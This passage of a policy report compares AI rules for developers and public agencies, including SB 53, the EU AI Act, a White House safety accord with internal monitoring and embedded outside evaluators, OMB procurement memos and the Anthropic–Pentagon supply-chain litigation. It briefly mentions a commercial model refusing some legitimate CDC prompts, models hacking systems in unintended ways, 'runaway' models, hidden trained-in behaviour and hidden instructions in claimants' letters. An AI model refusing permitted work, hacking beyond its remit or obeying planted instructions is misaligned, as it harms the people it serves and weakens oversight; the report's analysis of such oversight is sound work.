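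Only California's attorney general can seek these penalties under SB 53, and only New York's can under the RAISE Act. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under either law, although employees in California can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty. The dispute suggests that when a law holds developers to commitments they write themselves, a developer could protect itself by writing commitments that are hard to break.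 If the wording is ambiguous, a prosecutor has to prove what it meant.

The AI Act is more lenient with public bodies, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. A benefits office in one country could therefore be fined for a breach that would bring no fine in another. There is a reasonable argument for exempting public bodies, because a fine takes money from the services that claimants need. But the exemption leaves a gap in enforcement unless some authority can order the office to stop, compensate people, or discipline those responsible.

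For now the question is mostly theoretical, because legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027. Those duties are the part of the AI Act that would do most for people like the victims of the Dutch childcare scandal. Until they apply, a European benefits office has few obligations under the Act, apart from the bans on practices such as social scoring and some transparency rules. Uuk notes that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on the form that public bodies will use for their fundamental-rights assessments. Developers of the most advanced models became liable to large fines 16 months before public bodies have to follow the main rules.

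### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen to let developers enforce the rules on themselves. Mascellino describes the four layers of control in the September 2026 accord.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
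2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible and resembles how banks organise their risk management. It would fill the governance gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' safety frameworks, where internal audit often scored zero. But the accord sets no penalty, whereas a bank that neglects its controls can lose its licence. Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), President Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name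 any members.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies in the accord had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House announced this on 3 December, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they should audit against are settled. A company that misses either date faces embarrassment at most, unless the government finds another way to punish it. The government could exclude the company from federal contracts. The Federal Trade Commission could also pursue it for deceiving customers, but would need to show that a broken promise misled them.

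### Evaluators inside the companies

Two signatories have done more than the accord calls for. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR employees now have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

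OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is an improvement on ten days of testing before a release. People who work inside a company for months can read internal discussions, notice when staff ignore a warning, and ask follow-up questions. They can also study unreleased models, where the summer's incidents began. METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment gives an idea of how much an outsider misses, since the reviewers had only the company's report to work from.

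METR, however, lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR can only publish, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. An evaluator who expects to need access again may also soften a conclusion without being asked. Inspectors general at federal agencies are closer to bank examiners because they have a legal right to the agencies' records.

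### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed relying less on this goodwill and more on law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

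| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

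The MONITOR Act would change the burden of proof most clearly, because a developer would have to persuade the government before release instead of defending itself afterwards. That would suit irreversible harms, such as the spread of a dangerous model's weights. But the regulator would have to judge safety cases that METR's specialists find hard to judge, and a small office could either delay releases or approve everything.

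Unlike METR, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have government backing. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company hacked by a runaway model could sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. The liability rule would probably not help someone whose benefits stopped because a model misread a form, since the agency made that decision. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

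None of the three bills is close to becoming law. They will expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they are enacted first. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Sponsors may find more support when they reintroduce the bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

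### Which side is better enforced

Formally, developers face stronger enforcement than agencies do, at least where a law applies. The AI Office is independent of the companies it supervises, can obtain their models and can impose substantial fines. Even SB 53, with its small penalties, lets an outsider take a developer to court. M-25-21 imposes a stricter duty than either regime, since it requires an agency to stop using a system that does not comply, but the agency itself enforces that duty.

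Enforcement has so far been stronger in the public sector than against frontier developers. Veterans Affairs has withdrawn four systems from use, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, and Australia agreed to pay Robodebt's victims about A$587 million over two settlements. The AI Office has only sent letters to developers. The harshest known government action against a frontier developer was probably the American export-control order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, but that order was not based on any of the developer rules. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily.

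This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, which has had its powers for only four months, whereas Robodebt began in 2015 and the court approved the second settlement in 2026. Courts also dealt with most of these cases under general law on privacy, debt and due process, so the results provide little support for rules written specially for AI. The payments came after the harm, in some cases after the victim had died. Compensation cannot be the main way to enforce rules against a cyberattack on a power grid. The AI Office's power to act before or during a release is better suited to that risk.

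The American rules for agencies would be easier to fix than the rules for developers because the people who could check compliance are already in place. Suppose the inspector general at Veterans Affairs picked 20 of the department's 90 deployed high-impact uses at random each year and checked their inventory entries against the actual tests and assessments. If nine of the 90 entries claimed work that nobody had done, the inspector would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. OMB could then require the department to stop using that system, as its memo already provides.

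## Government contracts, where the two kinds of rules meet

A benefits agency that buys a fraud detection tool has no authority over the company that trained the tool's underlying model, and that company has no duties to the agency's claimants. A contract can partly make up for this. The agency can refuse to buy unless the supplier lets it test the tool, hands over documents and keeps claim files out of training data. The developer can require customers to accept a usage policy that limits what they do with the model. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic went to court in a dispute that began over such limits on military use.

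### What agencies must ask of suppliers

OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21. It sets rules for buying AI, which apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts once an agency renews or extends them. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

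| Subject | What the contract should achieve | How firm the instruction is |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before purchase | The agency tries out the system on offer | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Testing afterwards | The supplier gives the agency access and time to evaluate the system regularly | Required, but the supplier may run the tests under close monitoring |
| Agency data | The supplier never trains commercial models on non-public inputs or outputs without explicit consent | Terms on data required; agencies' procedures should include the ban |
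| High-impact uses | The agency can follow the practices in M-25-21 | Required |
| New versions | The supplier meets performance standards before an update, or restores the old version | Encouraged |
| Changing supplier | The agency can move its data and models elsewhere | Some protection required |

The testing terms are the most useful. When the agency evaluates a system independently, it must use its own test data, which the supplier should not be able to see. A contractor then can't tune the fraud tool to the claims the agency will test it on. The contract also must not stop officials from telling colleagues in the agency how the supplier tests or what it found.

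The terms on new versions are too weak. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that an update meet performance standards before it takes effect, and to consider requiring notice of new features. Suppose the developer updates the model the day after the agency's quarterly test, and the share of honest claims that the tool flags rises from 3% to 6%. With 99,000 honest claims a year, the tool would wrongly flag about 740 more people before the next test.

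Most agencies also buy through a contractor, which can promise only what the developer has promised it. If the developer's standard terms allow it to replace a model at short notice, the contractor cannot guarantee the agency six months with the old one. The claimant generally can't enforce any of these terms, because the contract is between the agency and its supplier. But the contract lets the agency withhold payment, a power over suppliers that M-25-21 does not give it.

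### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In December 2025 OMB added political conditions through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or M-26-04, which implements an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo applies to any large language model that an agency buys, whatever its use, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. New contracts must address two principles.

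- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

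Truth-seeking would help veterans whose disability claims are read by a model. Medical files have gaps, and if a model fills one with a guess, a veteran can lose a pension. An agency could test for this by removing one page from each of 200 old files and counting how often the model reports the missing page.

Neutrality is much harder to test. If someone asks a model whether voter-identification laws reduce turnout, a summary that one party considers fair may look slanted to the other. M-26-04 sets no pass mark and does not define dogma, so officials appointed by the party in power will in effect decide what counts as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them.

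The memo's documentation requirements may matter more than its principles. Agencies must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. Documents that developers write under their own commitments, or to satisfy California's SB 53, thus become part of a federal purchase. A footnote lets agencies use these documents more broadly to compare offers if the solicitation provides for it. The benefits agency could then prefer a model that resists hidden instructions in claimants' letters.

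M-26-04 also directs agencies to make its requirements "material" to payment, so they can end a contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. M-25-21 has no comparable sanction for a supplier whose model repeatedly misreads medical notes, although an agency could write one into the contract. M-26-04's political conditions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

A later clause would affect more of the civilian government. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the government, proposed standard contract language that would license agencies to use AI for any lawful government purpose. If that language overrode OpenAI's usage policy, claimants would lose the policy's human review requirement, which applies whether or not an agency classifies its system as high-impact.

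### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, accepted limits on its use of Anthropic's model Claude for about a year before objecting to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

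The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk before March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

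On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A month earlier, OMB had told civilian agencies to collect developers' use policies.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

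Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

On 2 March Michael signed the memo that called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable risk. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

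Civilian agencies had already begun to cut off access. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government on 3 March, and Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services also acted within days. The agencies did not have to find that Claude did their work badly, so a claims office that relied on it would have lost access because of a disagreement about weapons.

### What the Pentagon said it feared

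Michael's four-page memo is the main statement of the government's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions and had become increasingly hostile through the press.

The approval role referred to an offer Anthropic made in December 2025. As Michael later described it, the Pentagon could call the company to request a real-time exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander under attack would have little time to wait for an answer, though Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility.

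Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the one in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, based on media reports in the court record. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

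The litigation dispelled the fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or detect a breach of its usage policy, which is purely a promise by the customer. The government then relied on a different risk, that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to reflect the company's moral judgements without telling anyone.

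That is technically possible, because a developer's training determines what a model refuses to do and the Pentagon eventually has to replace old versions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court's record suggests malice, but the episode shows that a developer's precautions can obstruct legitimate public work.

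The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, which should catch most such problems. Testing may miss deliberately hidden behaviour, but that is true of every frontier developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon trusted the company.

### Two laws, two rulings

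Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. A California court temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

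| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | The government acted because of a contract term, not speech |
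| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Set aside the designation | Upheld the designation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She used a standard test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same even without the speech.

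Lin inferred the motive from what officials had said. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in force for two years without causing distrust, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

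She also held that § 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, that officials had skipped required procedures, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and on some claims against individual agencies.

Government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley, reports the government's assurance that defence contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon.

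The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the 2018 law, for which Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that a supplier can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive. Anthropic decides what Claude will and won't do by training each new version, and Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber".

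Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation. He reasoned that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. He added that any failure to give notice had become harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Judges often interpret a broad word by the words around it, and in this law "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

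Katsas has one good textual argument, that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute has "adversary". But Henderson's reading is more convincing. Every frontier developer shapes its model through training, so the majority's definition covers all of them, and a statute meant to single out dangerous suppliers would let the Pentagon pick any supplier it distrusts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words indicate the threats it had in mind.

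The rulings conflict less on the statutes than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. On free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Katsas's account explains the deadline, since Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term. It explains less well why the president banned Claude from agencies with no interest in weapons, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company. Lin reviewed those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

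### After the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It adds that an American company now gets less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation.

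The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government.

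In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for other contractors. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain Anthropic's contracts.

The government's conduct has been inconsistent. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy the model. Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside President Trump.

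### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received a Pentagon agreement in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. The contract language OpenAI published also allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and defined the limits largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a more explicit term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

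In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater". He was judging a competitor, on the day his own company lost its government business. OpenAI could reply that it kept some influence over how the military uses AI and that Anthropic lost most of its influence.

The two companies published similar aims, but their limits differed in what would happen if the law changed. Anthropic's prohibitions applied whether or not a use was legal. A limit that refers to current law and policy gives less protection if officials reinterpret the law or rewrite the policy, unless the contract specifies that the older version still applies. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and the department can amend it.

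### Should the government or the developer set the limits?

Those who side with the Pentagon argue first from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. They add that soldiers have to know a tool will work, and that the military could not plan an operation if every supplier imposed its own conditions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Katsas took up the point in his opinion, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

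Anthropic's supporters reply that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If an engine maker says its engine will fail above a certain altitude, the air force would be unwise to treat the warning as political. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where the company's objection was mainly about reliability, but it would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough.

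Surveillance raises a different problem, because a model might work well enough to make mass profiling practical. Suppose an analyst needs a day to profile one person from location records, purchases and social media posts that the government has bought or found online. A thousand analysts could profile about 250,000 people a year. If a model could build each profile for a dollar, profiling roughly every adult in the country would cost $270 million. Much of Americans' protection against such profiling has come from its cost rather than from any statute, so a rule allowing "any lawful use" would leave them with less protection than before.

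But it doesn't follow that a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's executives have no mandate to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept. The best defence of their refusal is the more modest claim that nobody should have to sell a product for a purpose they consider wrong, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argued that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

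Both sides largely accept that much. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Hegseth was free to buy from someone else. They disagree over whether the government may do more than stop buying from a company that refuses. The prospect of losing the contract already gives a developer a strong reason to compromise. A security label and a boycott also hurt the company's business with other customers, and they discourage other developers from warning the government about their own products.

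In return, the government can fairly expect certainty. A developer should state its prohibitions before it signs and keep them narrow enough for a commander to understand. It should not add new ones during the contract or reserve the right to decide individual cases by telephone. Anthropic's offer of real-time exceptions did not meet this standard. Its two written prohibitions mostly do, although "mass surveillance" could mean many things.

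### If another party takes power

An "any lawful use" clause would also apply under a president its supporters distrust. The executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court can intervene only if someone learns enough to sue. Today's contract would not stop a future administration from running the same model over location data from gun shows or churches.

The Pentagon's internal checks offer limited reassurance. Bot Mutiny summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026, the department had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions.

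If Anthropic may refuse to sell its model for surveillance, then another developer may, by the same right of conscience, refuse to let a future administration use its model to enforce gun laws or limits on carbon emissions. People who applaud Anthropic should consider that case too. Letting developers refuse is tolerable only if agencies can buy an adequate model from someone else.

Company policies do not last either. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A new owner, a financial crisis or a large enough contract could lead it to drop the remaining two.

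M-26-04 is also vulnerable to a change of administration. A future OMB director could keep the requirement of "ideological neutrality" word for word, decide that models approved under President Trump were partisan, and tell agencies to terminate contracts with developers that don't correct them. A developer that sells to the government for ten years may have to satisfy opposite ideas of neutrality with much the same model.

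A statute would be harder to change than a contract, a usage policy or a memo. If Congress prohibited the bulk profiling of Americans without a warrant, the limit would apply to every supplier and every president until Congress repealed it. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would then be much safer, because it would not permit such profiling.

### If the agency has only one supplier

When only one model is good enough, its developer's usage policy becomes public policy in practice, and the government has a real grievance because it cannot buy elsewhere. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors suggests that the Pentagon was not in that position for long, which weakens the case for treating Anthropic's refusal as an emergency. But he and the president allowed six months for the transition, which shows that replacing even one of several suppliers takes time.

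Developers can depend on one customer too. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. A smaller developer might not survive such a reaction, so its right to refuse would have little practical value.

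M-25-22's terms on portability and pricing are meant to stop suppliers from making it too expensive for civilian agencies to leave. But even if an agency can take its claims data to another supplier, a different model will make different mistakes, so the agency has to test the fraud tool again and revise its impact assessment before relying on the replacement. If the president orders the agency to stop using the old model immediately, it must either suspend the tool or run it on a new model that nobody has checked.

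The agency could prepare by running its secret set of test claims through a second developer's model every quarter. The extra computing would cost little compared with the officials' time. The agency would then know in advance whether the replacement flags more casual workers or misses more fraud than the current model. It could drop a supplier whose terms it found unacceptable, or keep paying claims after a dispute between that supplier and the White House.

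## Whether one framework can serve both

A contract connects one agency to one supplier, and most of its terms lapse when it ends. A common framework could set lasting duties for the developer, the contractor and the agency. Governments and standards bodies have already tried shared principles, a shared method, a single statute and a treaty. Each partly combines the rules for government use with those for developers, but either treats companies and public bodies differently or leaves each organisation to decide what the rules require of it.

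### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019. They call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, is robust and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed them. A 2024 update gave more attention to safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information.

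The same principles apply to a company that trains a frontier model and an office that pays benefits, but the OECD (2024) asks all "AI actors" to apply them "according to their respective roles", so each organisation has to work out what its role requires. For the fraud tool, the developer could publish a system card and the agency could add an entry to its inventory. Both could fairly say they had been transparent, but a claimant whose payment stopped would still not know that software had flagged the claim.

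The OECD has had more practical success with vocabulary. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, partly to cover generative AI. The definition roughly describes a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The OECD lists the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use it. A contractor that sells in several countries can therefore usually work out once whether its product counts as AI. But the definition leaves out simple calculations like Robodebt's, and those who use it share that gap.

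### NIST's method and the ISO standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. It divides risk management into four functions, which suit government agencies and developers equally well.

| Function | Benefits agency with the fraud tool | Developer of the model |
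|---|---|---|
| Govern | Name the official who can switch the tool off | Name the executive who can stop a release |
| Map | Work out whom the tool could harm, such as casual workers | Work out how strangers could misuse the model |
| Measure | Count the honest claimants among those flagged | Test whether the model helps with weapons or hacking |
| Manage | Change what happens after a flag, or stop using the tool | Add safeguards, limit access or delay the release |

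NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. An agency could carry out all four functions, find that 77% of flagged claimants are honest, and decide that this is acceptable.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of privacy, harmful bias, and problems that arise when one organisation builds on another's components. So a single document can cover both the developer's usual concerns and the claimant's, as well as the contractor's position between them. But the profile is also voluntary, so an organisation can choose to address only the risks it finds convenient.

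ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including a policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and a benefits agency or its contractor could apply for the same one.

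The internal audits would help with a weakness, since most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on involving internal auditors. But a certificate shows only that an organisation has a working process, so an agency could hold one even if its fraud tool flagged casual workers six times as often as everyone else.

### The EU and South Korea put both in one law

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models one set of duties, and suppliers and users of high-risk systems another. Both sets would apply to a fraud tool whose flags lead officials to cut benefits.

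1. The developer gives the contractor documentation about the model.
2. The contractor, as provider of the high-risk system, tests the tool and gives the agency instructions that state its accuracy and known risks.
3. The agency assigns trained people to oversee the tool and assesses its effects on fundamental rights.
4. A claimant who suffers an adverse decision can ask the agency for an explanation and complain to a national authority.

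As written, this is the most complete chain of duties among the instruments compared here. Only the developer's duties apply for now, because legislators have postponed the rest to December 2027.

An organisation's role can also change under the Act. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a public authority can be a provider as well as a deployer. If an agency starts using a general-purpose chatbot to decide who gets benefits, the agency can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the contractor's duties. This closes a gap by making someone responsible for testing the new use. But a few officials experimenting with a chatbot could also leave their ministry with duties it has no staff to perform.

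South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks. One requires transparency for generative and high-impact AI, another sets safety rules for frontier models, and the third adds wider duties on how organisations manage high-impact AI. The frontier track has the same training compute threshold as California's law.

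The high-impact track expressly covers government. In CSET's translation, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) counts as high-impact the AI that public institutions use to make decisions affecting the public, such as verifying that someone qualifies for a service. A tool that checks eligibility for benefits would fit that description.

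According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of high-impact AI must give a meaningful explanation of its results, including the main criteria and a summary of the training data. They must also have a plan to protect users and a way for humans to intervene. But they only have to "make efforts" to assess the AI's effects on fundamental rights, which is weaker than OMB's requirement.

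It is also less clear who has these duties. They fall on "AI business operators", which Eichen describes as entities engaged in business related to the AI industry. The contractor that sells the fraud tool is plainly one. A welfare office that uses the tool to decide claims is less obviously one, even though its decisions make the system high-impact. If the office is not an operator, the law classifies the tool by how the government uses it but regulates mainly the seller.

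IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique of the 2025 draft of the detailed rules, argues that the government favoured industry so strongly that the law's regulatory functions became largely symbolic. It cites as an example the government's renaming of the "National AI Committee" to the "National AI Strategy Committee". MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that rules approved in July set out which AI products get priority in public procurement. The same law therefore promotes AI purchases by public bodies and regulates the products they buy. OMB has a similar conflict, but a single law for both sectors extends it to developers.

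### A treaty with different duties for governments and companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and companies, but not equally.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) convention requires a country that joins to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the country must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

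The contractor that runs the fraud tool for an agency would probably be acting on the agency's behalf, so the full convention would cover its work. This improves on OMB's memo, which applies to contractors only through the agency. The developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers, however, would probably fall under the looser duty.

According to Stoyanova, the first drafts applied "regardless of whether" a public or private body carried out the activity, and gave people specific rights, such as access to records and human review. The negotiators removed both in a draft published in July 2023. The countries' negotiating positions remain confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell who wanted these changes.

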